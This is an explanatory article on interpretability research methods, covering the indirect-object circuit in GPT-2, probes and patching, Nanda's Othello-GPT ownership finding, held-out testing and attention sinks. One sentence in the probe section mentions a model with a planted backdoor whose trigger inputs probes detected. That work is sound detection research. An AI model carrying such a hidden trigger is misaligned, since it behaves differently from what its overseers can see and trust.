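# Forming and discarding hypotheses in interpretability research

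## What researchers see inside a language model

Interpretability research is the study of how neural networks produce their outputs. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch that works from a network's weights, which are the numbers it learned in training, and its activations, which are the numbers it computes while processing an input. Most of this work concerns large language models, the networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that developers design only the training process and almost never understand the mechanisms it produces. So researchers work backwards, breaking the trained network into parts, forming hypotheses about what the parts do and how they interact, and testing those hypotheses. When a test fails, they revise either the hypotheses or the way they divided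 up the network.

In interpretability research, a hypothesis is a guess about how a model produces a behaviour, and it must be specific enough that some observation would count against it. "This part copies a name from earlier in the sentence into the output" is a hypothesis, but "the model understands grammar" is too vague to be one.

### The parts of a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model used in much of the early interpretability research, the list has 768 entries. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream at that token's position. Every later part of the model reads from the stream and adds its output back in. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) calls the stream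 the model's main "information highway."

The adding matters a great deal to researchers. Leaving aside some rescaling steps, the stream at the end of the model equals

starting vector + everything the attention heads wrote + everything the MLP layers wrote

and so a researcher can take the sum apart and examine what one part contributed.

Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head computes a weight for that position and every earlier one, takes a weighted mix of information from them, and writes the result into the stream. The table of these weights is the head's attention pattern. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers work on one position at a time. Each layer expands the vector into a longer list of numbers, passes each number through a simple non-linear function, and compresses the list back to the original size. The entries of the longer list are the layer's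 neurons.

After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into logits, one score for each token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. The difference between two tokens' logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so it is a convenient measure of how strongly the model favours one token over the other.

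For a sentence of 14 tokens, GPT-2 small produces 144 attention patterns (12 layers with 12 heads each) and about half a million neuron activations. A researcher can print all of these values, but it is hard to work out what they mean.

### A sentence with two names

In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues tried to explain how GPT-2 small performs indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object, rather than "John", the subject. Across more than 100,000 such generated sentences, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The average logit difference between the two names was 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of the right name.

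Researchers still use the task as a test case for practical reasons. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), an audit of the same model, lists some of them: the right answer is a single token, success is easy to score, and researchers can vary the names, places and sentence structure one at a time.

Four tools recur in work of this kind.

*Activation patching* copies an internal value from a run on one input into a run on another, to see how the output changes. For example, in a second prompt Mary might do the giving, so that the right answer is "John". If copying one head's output from that run into the original run moves the answer from "Mary" towards "John", the copied value contains something that affects the choice. Patching shows where in the model a value affects the output and by how much, but not what the copied numbers mean. It also can't detect the effect of anything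 the two prompts have in common.

*Ablation* means removing a part's contribution to see how much the model's behaviour relies on it. The crude way is to set the contribution to zero, but Wang and colleagues found this noisy, perhaps because later parts depend on the average value as a baseline. They instead replaced the contribution with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. This average still indicates that there is a name at that position, but not which name it is.

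A *probe* is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read a property from a model's internal values, such as which of the two names occurs twice. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it, since later layers may never read it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress this limit in *Understanding AI from the Inside* and recommend probes mainly as a source of hypotheses. Presence can be enough when the goal is only detection. They describe a model with a planted backdoor in which simple probes almost perfectly separated the inputs that triggered it from those that did not.

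A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network, which a researcher trains to approximate an activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Each entry is a direction in activation space, and many entries respond to one recognisable topic or pattern of text. The entries used for a given input are candidates for what the model is representing, but Barez and colleagues warn that many of the entries may play no causal role.

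### Where, what and how

Hypotheses about IOI come in three kinds, and evidence for one kind can leave the others wide open.

Some hypotheses are about where in the model a computation happens. Wang and colleagues used a refined form of patching that replaces a head's output only along chosen routes, here the direct route to the logits. They applied it to each head at the final position. Only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect, and replacing any of three of them sharply reduced the model's preference for "Mary". That result alone supports only a claim about location. The researchers then examined attention patterns and found that these heads attended mostly to the position of the correct name. They also ran name tokens through the heads' weights. The same name was among the top five predictions in more than 95% of cases, compared with under 20% for an average head. Based on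 this evidence, they called them name-mover heads.

Other hypotheses concern what information the model represents. Wang and colleagues found four heads in earlier layers that steer the name movers towards "Mary" and away from "John", but this did not show what information those heads were passing along. They could have been passing along the identity of the repeated word (avoid "John") or its place in the sentence (avoid the position where the repeated name first appeared). Both hypotheses predict the same answer on the running example, so the researchers built inputs that preserved one signal and reversed the other. Both signals mattered, but position mattered more.

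The third kind is about the procedure the model follows. Wang and colleagues proposed three steps: find the names, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Rivals are easy to think of. "Output the second name" works for the running example but fails when the sentence begins "When Mary and John". A more serious rival is the grammatical rule "output whichever name is not the subject of the last clause".

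One of their experiments, designed to make the model fail, bears on this choice. They inserted a sentence that mentions Mary again, such as "Mary had a good day", so that both names occurred twice. GPT-2 small then favoured the wrong name 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the inserted sentence mentioned John instead, the figure was 0.4%, so adding a sentence was not enough to cause the errors. An additional "Mary" should make no difference to a model that goes purely by grammatical subject, so the result counts against that rival hypothesis. But the result is also hard to reconcile with the three steps. If the model discarded every repeated name, it would have no names left to choose from, but it still favoured the right one about three times in four. Wang and colleagues say that they do not fully understand what happens on these sentences.

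### Why the evidence is messy

IOI is about as clean as natural behaviour gets, and the evidence is still hard to read.

Much of a language model's machinery runs on every input. In the indirect object identification (IOI) task, GPT-2 small has to predict that a name comes next as well as choose between "Mary" and "John", and on average it gives the right name a probability of only 49%. Measuring the difference between the two names' logits cancels some of this shared work, but ablation doesn't. When Wang and colleagues knocked out MLP layers one at a time, only the loss of the first layer badly hurt performance on the task. That layer may do early processing that GPT-2 small needs for nearly any text, though someone looking for the IOI mechanism could easily read the result as a discovery about names. Repeating the ablation on sentences unrelated to the task would help distinguish the two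 explanations.

Redundancy causes the opposite mistake. The model could still do the task after researchers removed any single later MLP layer, but not after they removed all of them together. Similarly, when they removed the name mover heads, other attention heads took over. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) examined IOI in six models, including versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen, and found similar redundancy in five. The experiments removed a small set of task-relevant directions from the stream at two places, the repeated name and the end of the sentence. The score runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect discrimination. In those five models, removal at the repeated name alone left the score between 0.76 and 0.88, and removal at the end alone left it between 0.72 and 0.97. Removal at both places lowered it to 0.55 or less. With a larger set of directions,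 removal at one place was sometimes enough. A part whose ablation has little effect may therefore be idle or may have a substitute, and researchers cannot tell which from that ablation alone.

Activations also come without labels. A neuron's activation is just a number, and many neurons respond strongly to several things that seem unrelated to a human reader. The leading explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that models represent more features than their vectors have dimensions, so the features have to overlap. Barez and colleagues call this a hypothesis, not an established fact. Sharkey and colleagues add that networks do not divide naturally into neurons, heads or layers, so the units that are easiest to name may be the wrong ones to explain. "Name mover" is a human label for what certain heads did on a certain family of sentences, and the same heads may do other things on other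 text.

Finally, researchers usually have no answer key to check a hypothesis against. Good performance on the task cannot serve as one. He, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed this for IOI in *Same behavior, different mechanism*. They compared GPT-2 small with five models of the same architecture that differ from one another only in the random seed of their training. All six were between 98.9% and 99.8% accurate. The researchers then looked for the smallest set of heads that they could overwrite with values from another prompt to reliably switch the output to that prompt's answer. This set had three heads in GPT-2 small and two in each of the other five models.

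Wang and colleagues' circuit for the same task in GPT-2 small, meaning the subset of parts they proposed as responsible for the behaviour, contains 26 heads. This doesn't conflict with the figure of three, which is the size of the smallest set that can switch the answer, because the 26 are an attempt to list the heads that take part in producing it. But a newcomer who asked how many heads IOI takes could be given either number, and there is no definitive description of the mechanism to check it against. Narrower claims are easier to settle. He and colleagues registered 223 claims about larger models, mostly of the form "some set of at most so many heads carries the answer", and established 220 of them by experiment at an error rate they had fixed beforehand.

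### Beyond a single token

In IOI the model has to produce only one word, but current models write long passages of reasoning before they answer, and many work as agents that take hundreds of actions in a row. Barez and colleagues note that most methods for finding circuits still explain the choice of one specific token, and that behaviour spanning many tokens remains hard to analyse this way. Researchers therefore also read the reasoning text, change a detail in the prompt and run the model again, or compare what an agent does in two versions of a situation. These methods also provide evidence about hypotheses, often with much less effort. In one 2026 experiment that Barez and colleagues cite, AI agents with tools for reading a model's activations were no better at predicting its behaviour under changed conditions than agents that had only the transcript. Outputs alone can miss internal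 differences, though. Six models with nearly identical scores on IOI did not all need the same number of heads.

### Advice from practitioners

Much of the written advice on how to reason with such evidence comes from Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, according to the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours. *How I Think About My Research Process* (Nanda, 2025), the first in a series of guides, divides a project into stages. After choosing a problem, the researcher begins with *exploration*, gathering information, often without a clear hypothesis. *Understanding* begins when the researcher can write down specific hypotheses and test them by gathering evidence for and against each. In *distillation*, the researcher reduces the findings to a few claims, with evidence strong enough to persuade a sceptic.

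These guides reflect one supervisor's experience, not measured results. In *How I Think About My Research Process*, Nanda, who had supervised more than 20 papers by then, warns that the advice heavily reflects that experience and may not work for other people. The guide doesn't compare projects that followed the advice with projects that didn't. Nanda's aims have also changed. In a later talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda described how the team turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to work that it judges by proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks chosen to show whether an understanding is useful.

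## Moving between open exploration and targeted testing

Exploration and targeted testing can look alike because they often use the same tools on the same model, but they differ in what counts as success. Exploration succeeds if the researcher learns something, even if it is only that the original question made no sense. Targeted testing, which makes up most of Nanda's understanding stage, succeeds if the researcher reaches a justified conclusion about one stated claim, whether the claim turns out to be true or false. An afternoon of plotting that turns up three odd neurons and no explanation is therefore useful as exploration but poor as testing, since it doesn't settle a claim.

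*How I Think About My Research Process* recommends that researchers who are exploring keep asking whether they are getting enough information for the time they spend. When they are testing a hypothesis, they should also ask whether what they are learning is relevant, since a fascinating result may have no bearing on that hypothesis.

Nanda describes two common errors of timing. One is believing, at the start of a project, that one should already have a hypothesis. Junior researchers who believe this get stuck because they expect an obvious next experiment and feel bad when they can't find one. Nanda suggests accepting the confusion as normal and running many quick experiments that might teach something. The other error is to stop exploring as soon as one plausible hypothesis turns up. Nanda advises first looking for observations the hypothesis doesn't explain and asking what else could have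 produced the results, since the truth is often something nobody has thought of yet.

In practice, exploration and testing overlap. Nanda recommends exploring through "micro-hypotheses", guesses that a researcher can test within minutes. For example, a researcher might guess that a neuron responds when the corner of the board is empty, and get a first answer from twenty board positions. Such a check resembles targeted testing, but its purpose is to find out what to ask next, so the answer only has to be good enough to guide the next few minutes of work. The approach becomes risky when a researcher builds on a dozen such answers without rechecking them.

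### The puzzle about Othello-GPT

A 2023 project by Nanda shows these shifts in unusual detail because Nanda published an account of the working process, including dead ends, alongside the results. The core of the project took about 20 hours over two and a half days.

The subject was a model that plays Othello, a two-player board game on an 8×8 grid. Players take turns placing a disc of their own colour, black or white. This flips any straight line of the opponent's discs caught between the new disc and another of the player's own, and a move is legal only if it flips at least one disc. One move can flip discs on the far side of the board, and a disc can change colour many times in a game.

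In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to continue lists of Othello moves. The version that Nanda studied has eight layers and was trained on 20 million games of random legal play. The model produced legal moves almost every time, though it was trained without the rules or any description of the board. To test whether it tracked the board internally, Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the model's activations. Linear probes, which can only take weighted sums of the activations, got 20.4% of squares wrong, while probes with one extra non-linear layer got 1.7% wrong. The researchers then altered the activations until the non-linear probe's output matched a different board, and the model switched to moves that were legal on that board.

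The natural interpretation was that Othello-GPT stores the board in a non-linear form. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* (2023), Nanda explains why this seemed suspicious. A powerful probe can do some of the computing itself. In the extreme case, it could extract the list of moves and compute the board from that. (The non-linear probes failed on an untrained network, which is evidence against the extreme case but not against milder ones.) Also, a transformer consists largely of matrix multiplications, so its later layers can easily use any property that earlier layers have stored as a direction in activation space. Nanda therefore expected that the model stored simpler features linearly and that the probe was computing the colours from them. But the success of the editing experiment suggested that the representation was non-linear, and Nanda regarded the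 question as open. The interpretability researcher Chris Olah had predicted in advance that the probe was computing on top of a linear representation, while Martin Wattenberg, one of Li's co-authors, thought the representation was non-linear.

### Twenty hours, step by step

Nanda began with open exploration, spending the first hours playing Othello against a computer to learn the game, writing plotting tools, and saving the model's activations on 100 games.

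The first real experiment measured how much each layer's output directly raised or lowered the logits of possible next moves (the layer's attribution scores). MLP layers 5 and 6 and attention layer 7 stood out, counting from 0. Splitting the attention layers into heads didn't help, and Nanda was stuck.

Nanda then plotted attention patterns and noticed that some heads attended only to moves of the same parity (odd or even) as the current one. Unless someone passes, those are all moves by the player who has just moved. In hindsight this was a strong clue, but Nanda did not realise what it meant. A head that helped track black's discs would presumably attend to black's moves no matter who had just played, but these heads switched between black's and white's moves every turn.

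Being stuck prompted the first change, from a broad survey to a very narrow question. This was still exploration, because Nanda had no hypothesis to test. The plan was to use activation patching on two games that differed in one move. Nanda could not think of a principled way to change an early move without upsetting everything after it, so took the first 30 moves of an arbitrary game and changed only the last one, from square H0 to square G0. This made a third square, C0, illegal as the next move when it had previously been legal. The effect of copying any activation from the original run into the altered run was then easy to score:

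share restored = (C0 logit after patching − C0 logit in altered run) ÷ (C0 logit in original run − C0 logit in altered run)

A score of 0 means that the copied value made no difference, and 1 means that it restored the original logit completely.

Among whole layers, MLP layers 0, 5 and 6 had the largest effects. Nanda compared individual neurons' direct contributions to C0 in the two runs and found about ten that seemed to matter. After a detour to look at neurons in general, with no particular goal, he patched the neurons whose activations differed most. Copying values from the altered run into the original broke nothing, so none of these neurons was necessary on its own. But when he copied values in the other direction, a single neuron, number 1393 in layer 5 (L5N1393), surprisingly restored 75% of the effect. Both results make sense if the model has backups. Li and colleagues had trained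 it with dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and so encourages redundancy.

The 75% figure prompted the second change. Nanda stopped surveying layers and concentrated on why this neuron mattered so much. Nanda found neurons in the last layer that seemed to compensate for missing parts, but judged this to be a side effect of dropout and did not pursue it. A more direct approach was to check when L5N1393 was active. Nanda had run 50 games, about 3,000 moves, and looked at the 30 positions where the neuron's activation was highest.

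In some of these positions square D1 was black and E2 was white, and in others the colours were reversed. Within a game the neuron was active on every other move, but on odd moves in some games and even moves in others. This suggested recoding the board by ownership, so Nanda multiplied it by −1 on alternate moves, making 1 an opponent's disc and −1 a disc of the player to move. Averaged over the 30 positions, D1 was exactly 1 and E2 exactly −1, so in every position the opponent held D1 and the player held E2. C0, D1 and E2 lie on a diagonal, so with those discs in place C0 is a legal move if it is empty.

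So far this was a micro-hypothesis about one neuron. Nanda glanced at the top examples for some other highly active neurons and found a few more that made sense in terms of ownership but not colour. These suggested a much larger idea, which Nanda wrote down at once. Perhaps the model stored the whole board linearly as "mine" and "theirs", and linear probes had failed because they were trained to detect black and white.

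The idea would explain why the linear probe failed. For an occupied square, let r = 1 if the disc belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let s = 1 if black is to move and −1 if white is. The disc's colour, with black as 1 and white as −1, is then r × s. If the model stores r and s as directions and the four combinations are equally common, colour has zero correlation with either one, and no weighted sum of the two predicts it better than chance. A non-linear probe can multiply them. But if a researcher trains the probe only on positions where black is to move, s is always 1, so colour equals r and a linear probe should work.

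After making this prediction, Nanda made the third change, from exploration to targeted testing. Nanda's instinct was to validate the idea on many more neurons first, but Nanda went straight to training a linear probe, partly because the idea would matter so much if true and partly because it was time to leave for work. Nanda had never trained a probe, guessed the training settings, and chose layer 6 because it seemed late enough to be safe.

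Leaving exploration at the first plausible hypothesis is normally an error, but it was reasonable here because the test took little effort and success would have been hard to explain otherwise. If the model had no linear record of ownership, discarding half the moves should not have made the linear probe work. Failure would have been much less informative, since a beginner's mistake in training the probe could also have caused it. Nanda would then have had to go back and do the checks he had skipped.

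### What the probe found

The probe worked almost perfectly on the middle part of each game. Nanda had left out the first and last five moves, which made the task somewhat easier than the one Li and colleagues had set. As the ownership hypothesis predicts, a probe trained on black's turns also worked on white's turns after Nanda swapped the labels, though less well in the corners, and the directions found by the two separate probes were nearly negatives of each other.

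Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, repeated the work more carefully, with a test set of 1,000 games held out of training. The figures below come from layer 6, except the one for the guess that uses no activations.

| Method | Squares right |
| --- | --- |
| Linear probe on an untrained network | 34.4% |
| Always guessing the likeliest colour for that square and move | 61.8% |
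| Linear probe for black, white or empty | 74.8% |
| Non-linear probe for black, white or empty | 98.7% |
| Linear probe for mine, yours or empty | 99.6% |

The editing experiments tested whether the model uses this information. During the original weekend, Nanda reversed the "mine or theirs" value of a chosen square in the residual stream and checked which moves the model then favoured. This mostly worked, but Nanda had to adjust the strength of the edit from case to case and called this the weakest part of the investigation. Newly legal moves also tended to get lower probabilities than moves that had been legal all along. Nanda and colleagues later ran a systematic version on 1,000 test cases. With no edit, the model's top moves contained an average of 2.72 errors when scored against the altered board. Adding the probe's direction to the residual stream cut this to 0.10, about the same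 as the 0.12 for the original, much more complicated method.

The paper also explained the clue Nanda had missed. Some attention heads attended only to "my" moves and others only to "your" moves, alternating at each turn, as expected if the model computes ownership.

A result in the same paper sent the researchers back to exploration. If Othello-GPT first works out the board and then uses it to choose legal moves, the correct board should appear in an earlier layer than the correct moves. Nanda and colleagues found that from about move 30 onwards, the correct moves sometimes appeared first, and that this became more common as the game went on. They speculated that when few squares are empty, the model may have shortcuts that don't need the whole board. Edits to the board still changed the moves in late positions, so the model was still using the board. These findings were consistent with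 the ownership hypothesis but contradicted the broader claim that the model always works out the whole board before choosing its moves.

### Later studies of Othello-GPT

The central finding has held up in chess-playing language models. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) note in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* that linear probes on these models succeed for "mine" and "yours" but fail for white and black.

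In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) compared the old linear probe for black and white with a baseline that uses which player placed each disc but ignores flips. The baseline got 80% of squares right and the probe about 75%, so the probe's accuracy, which might look like partial success, was no evidence that the model tracks flips. For the ownership version, the same kind of baseline got 81% and the linear probe 99%, which is most of the possible improvement over the baseline. Running this comparison in 2022 would have made the weakness of the black-and-white probe plainer, but it would not have suggested ownership as the alternative.

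In 2024 Lin and colleagues reported evidence that the model computes the board with a "bag of heuristics", many separate rules that each cover a small part of the board, rather than one compact procedure. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) cite one of these rules, which a neuron in layer 1 carries out. If a player has just taken A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron pushes the model towards treating B4, C4 and D4 as "theirs". This rule is sometimes wrong, because B4 or C4 may belong to the other player. Lin and colleagues found that later layers correct the error. They described their report as interim and could not rule out that the model also has a compact procedure.

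Singh and colleagues automated the search for such neurons. For each neuron, they fitted a decision tree, a short sequence of yes-or-no questions about the board, to predict its activation. In layer 5, where Nanda had found L5N1393, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. So Nanda's neuron was far from unusual, and a search that started from a different move might well have found a similar one. To check that the rules mattered, the researchers removed the neurons associated with one pattern that makes a square legal. They then compared positions containing that pattern with positions where a different pattern made the same square legal. Outside the central 4×4 block, the square's logit fell by 1.85 on average in the matching positions and by 0.68 in the others. But the move's probability dropped below 1% of its original value in only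 7.7% of the matching positions, compared with 0.76% of the others. Singh and colleagues conclude that the model has other mechanisms that their rules miss.

The linear description may be less final than it seemed in 2023. A standard set of linear probes uses 192 separate directions, one for each combination of 64 squares and three states. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) trained a probe that learns one vector for each square, one for each state, and a rule for combining them. It matched the linear probes' 99% accuracy with little more than half as many parameters, and they could recover the 192 directions from it almost exactly. They suggest that the separate directions may be projections of a more structured representation. Their edits to the board also brought errors close to zero, but this is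 probably a best-case result because they tried a range of edit strengths on each test case.

There is also a limit to how far these findings generalize. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) reports that the model trained on random games gives little probability to illegal moves, with the share rising to 7.1% near the end of the game. But it also describes work by Vafa and colleagues on a sister model trained on championship games. That model may accept a move after one opening and reject it after another that leads to the same board, and it mostly produces invalid games when a small fraction of its moves are replaced by other legal ones. A researcher who had happened to pick the championship model might have spent the same 20 hours and found a much less orderly result.

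### The case for exploring first

People often read the Othello story as an argument for exploring before testing. That argument depends on several premises, and the story supports some better than others.

A test can only decide between hypotheses that somebody has stated. In 2022, for example, researchers used probes to test whether Othello-GPT represented black and white pieces linearly or non-linearly. The non-linear probe was more accurate, but no amount of extra data would have led that comparison to the answer that the model represents pieces as "mine" and "theirs", because that hypothesis was not among the options.

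This case gives less clear support to the next premise, that the right hypothesis is usually missing at the outset. Olah had predicted an underlying linear representation without doing this exploration, and Nanda later learned that Haoxing Du had made the same observation about ownership in models that play Go. Someone who took Olah's prediction seriously could have asked which simple features might combine to give a disc's colour, and "whose turn is it?" is not a very obscure candidate. Careful thought, or wider reading of work on other games, might have led to the hypothesis without the 20 hours, though nobody involved seems to have found it that way.

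The argument also holds only if varied, easy observations help to supply the missing hypothesis. They did in this case, but not automatically. The attention heads showed the relevant pattern early on, and Nanda learned nothing from it. A much narrower look at a single neuron worked, where the possible meanings were few enough to try one after another. This fits Nanda's advice to prefer depth over breadth, and it suggests that "explore first" is poor advice if people take it to mean looking at everything.

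Finally, exploring has to be quick compared with testing the wrong hypothesis. It is quick on a small model of a game with known rules. Nanda could make a new plot in minutes, generate legal positions at will and check any idea about the board against the actual board. Most questions about large language models have no such rules to check answers against, and an experiment may take days, so it may be better to think longer before running anything.

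Nanda warns against generalising from a single example, says the project's success was probably lucky, and questions whether beginners, who lack the experience to know which checks they can safely skip, should work so fast. People are also less likely to publish a detailed account of a weekend that led nowhere, so readers can't tell how many similar projects failed for each one that succeeded.

### A gorilla in the data

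Some people make a stronger claim, that having a hypothesis can stop researchers from noticing things. Yanai and Lercher (2020), in *A hypothesis is a liability*, tested this with students. They invented a dataset of 1,786 people's body mass index and the number of steps each had taken on a certain day, with men and women in separate files. Anyone who plotted steps against body mass index would see a picture of a gorilla. One group of students had three specific hypotheses to consider, including that men and women differed in their average number of steps. The other group was asked only what they concluded from the data.

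The students without hypotheses were almost five times more likely to find it. Yanai and Lercher modelled the study on a psychology experiment in which people count basketball passes in a video and about half fail to notice a person in a gorilla suit.

Felin and colleagues (2021), in *The data-hypothesis relationship*, object that a gorilla is irrelevant to the questions that the data could answer. They compare it to a gorilla-shaped cloud, which a meteorologist can fail to notice without missing anything about the weather. They also regard the design as misdirection, since the experimenters gave one group a distracting task and then counted the distraction against it. Their deeper objection is that observation without hypotheses is impossible. Researchers cannot learn what to look for from data alone, so they always bring some idea of what might matter. Felin and colleagues therefore recommend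 replacing a hypothesis that blinds people with a better one.

In their answer, *The data-hypothesis conversation*, Yanai and Lercher accept that exploration produces many false ideas and blind alleys. They argue that exploration and targeted testing fail in different ways and that science needs both.

The experiment supports the modest conclusion that students who had specific tests to run were less likely to make the one plot that would have shown them something odd, or to look at it properly. But the group with hypotheses also had more to do, so the design can't separate the effect of holding a hypothesis from the effect of being busy. The experiment also doesn't show that the students who found the gorilla would have been better at finding a real relationship between exercise and weight.

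Felin and colleagues' deeper objection applies well to the Othello project. Nanda had no hypothesis about ownership at first, but did expect the model to store simple features as directions, and had a good idea of what kinds of computation a transformer can easily perform. Those expectations explain why Nanda doubted the non-linear result and why, after seeing a pattern in one neuron, Nanda tried a linear probe. The exploration relied on prior ideas throughout, but it was not committed to one specific claim, which is all that the distinction between exploration and testing requires.

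### Testing a guess on fresh evidence

When a researcher explores a lot of data and picks out the most striking pattern, checking it against the same data can't count as a test, because they chose the pattern for how striking it looked there.

The size of the problem is easy to underestimate. Suppose that, in a given small sample of positions, a neuron has a 1 in 1,000 chance of showing some neat but accidental pattern. Layer 5 of Othello-GPT has 2,048 neurons. If they behave independently, the chance that at least one shows such a pattern is

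1 − 0.999^2048 ≈ 0.87

so a researcher who scans the whole layer will probably find one. If the researcher then draws new positions and looks at the same neuron again, an accident has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of recurring. A real pattern should come back nearly every time.

This worry applied to Nanda's 30 top positions. They came from only 50 games, and neighbouring positions in a game share most of their discs, so they amounted to fewer than 30 independent observations. On their own, they would have been thin evidence that the model represents ownership. The probe was a much better test because it had to succeed on the whole board, whereas the guess came from a few neurons and a few squares. The editing experiments then tested whether the model's moves would change as predicted. The later test on 1,000 held-out games removed any remaining suspicion that the probe had merely fitted its training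 data.

It also helps that Nanda wrote the idea down before training the probe. A dated research log separates the results that suggested a claim from later results that could have contradicted it. Without one, researchers tend to forget the order and can report an observation that inspired the hypothesis as confirmation of it. Olah's advance prediction has some value as evidence for the same reason. Garg similarly recommends deciding what a probe's score will be compared with before looking at the score.

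Nanda's guides advise keeping a running document of highlights during exploration. The document is useful for spotting connections, but it is a bad source of test cases because its entries were chosen for being interesting. For case studies meant to support a claim, Nanda recommends choosing examples at random. Similarly, when Nanda adjusted the strength of an edit until it worked on a particular game, the result on that game no longer measured how reliable the edit was. Choosing the strength on some games and reporting the results on others avoids this problem.

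Fresh examples protect against accidents of the sample, but new sentences from the same template can repeat the flaw that first misled the researcher. New games for the same network also can't establish whether a hypothesis holds for a network trained differently, as the championship model shows. If a failed test leads the researcher to revise the hypothesis, the test examples have helped suggest the new version, so testing it requires another set. This is easy for Othello, since a short program can generate another thousand games. But someone studying a rare failure in a large language model may have only a few dozen examples, and has to decide before starting how many to set aside unread for testing.

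## What an attention pattern does and does not show

An attention pattern is often one of the first things an interpretability researcher plots. It is a grid of weights with the words of the prompt along both edges. A bright square in the row for "to" and the column for "Mary" means the head gave a large weight to the position of "Mary" when it processed "to". These weights are only one of the two factors that determine the head's output.

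Let x_j stand for the residual stream at position j as the head receives it. The head's output at position i is

output_i = a_i1 × f(x_1) + a_i2 × f(x_2) + … + a_ii × f(x_i)

Here a_ij is the attention weight from position i to position j. The weights in each row are never negative and add up to 1. The other factor, f(x_j), is the vector the head would write if all its attention went to position j. The head computes it by multiplying x_j by two learned matrices and, in some models, adding a constant. The familiar picture of an attention pattern shows the weights but not f(x_j).

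### Large weights on small vectors

Suppose a head puts a weight of 0.9 on a position whose transformed vector has length 0.1, and a weight of 0.1 on a position whose transformed vector has length 3. Their contributions have lengths 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and 0.1 × 3 = 0.3. The position with the fainter square in the attention pattern contributes more than three times as much as the one with the brighter square.

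Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, found this throughout BERT, an older Google language model. Earlier work had shown that BERT's heads put very large weights on commas, periods and the separator token that marks the end of a passage, yet changing the weights on the separator hardly affected BERT's predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues ran 992 Wikipedia passages through the model and multiplied each weight by the length of the transformed vector it applies to. They found that these tokens contributed little. The rank correlation between weight and length was −0.69 for the separator, so the two factors largely cancelled out, compared with only −0.06 for ordinary words.

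They also found that BERT gives common words shorter vectors but not lower weights, so a picture of the weights would miss this entirely.

A contribution's length can also mislead, because two long contributions may point in opposite directions and cancel, or one may point in a direction that no later part of the model uses.

### Resting on the first token

Many heads in language models put most of their attention on the first position, whatever word is there. Researchers call this an attention sink. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, measured it in GPT-2 small, the model from the IOI work, on 300 samples of ordinary text, maths problems and computer code. In the eight layers between the third and the last, positions in the second half of a sample gave the first position an average weight of 0.563. In a typical prompt to the much larger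 Llama 3.1 405B, the figure is almost 80%, according to Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*

A likely reason is that the weights must add up to 1, so a head must put its attention somewhere even when it has no information to move. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the marker at the start of the text. The marker's vector is the shortest and the apostrophe's is the longest, so the head writes very little when it attends to the marker. A researcher who plotted this head only on passages without apostrophes would see a bright first column and might wrongly conclude that the head does something with the start of the text.

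Ran-Milo and colleagues also worked out why GPT-2's heads attend there. A head computes a query vector from position i and a key vector from position j, and their dot product is a score, which softmax turns into a weight. In GPT-2, the query and key each include a learned constant, b_Q and b_K:

score_ij = (x_i W_Q + b_Q) · (x_j W_K + b_K)

Multiplying this out gives four terms. Two of them are the same for every j, and softmax ignores anything added equally to all the scores. That leaves

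(x_i W_Q) · (x_j W_K) + b_Q · (x_j W_K)

The left-hand term depends on both positions, so it can reflect a match between them, while the right-hand term depends only on j and so directs attention from every position towards the same place. Ran-Milo and colleagues found that the right-hand term was unusually large for the first position, and then altered the model to find out why.

| Change to GPT-2 small | Average weight on the first position |
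| --- | --- |
| None | 0.563 |
| Erase the first word but keep its position signal | 0.561 |
| Give the first word the position signal of the second place | 0.017 |
| Set b_Q to zero | 0.251 |
| Hide from the keys the three stream entries where the first position's signal is strongest | 0.367 |
| Hide three random entries instead | 0.563 |

So in GPT-2, the position rather than the word attracts the attention. This explanation doesn't directly apply to other models, since some have no b_Q or no learned position signals and still develop attention sinks.

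The purpose of sinks is less clear. Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks stop a deep model from blending its positions together too much. When they changed one word of a prompt in Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", the change spread much further through the model without the start marker. This supports their account, but some of the extra spread may be a side effect of putting the model in an unfamiliar state. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that removing the marker can badly degrade models trained to rely on it.

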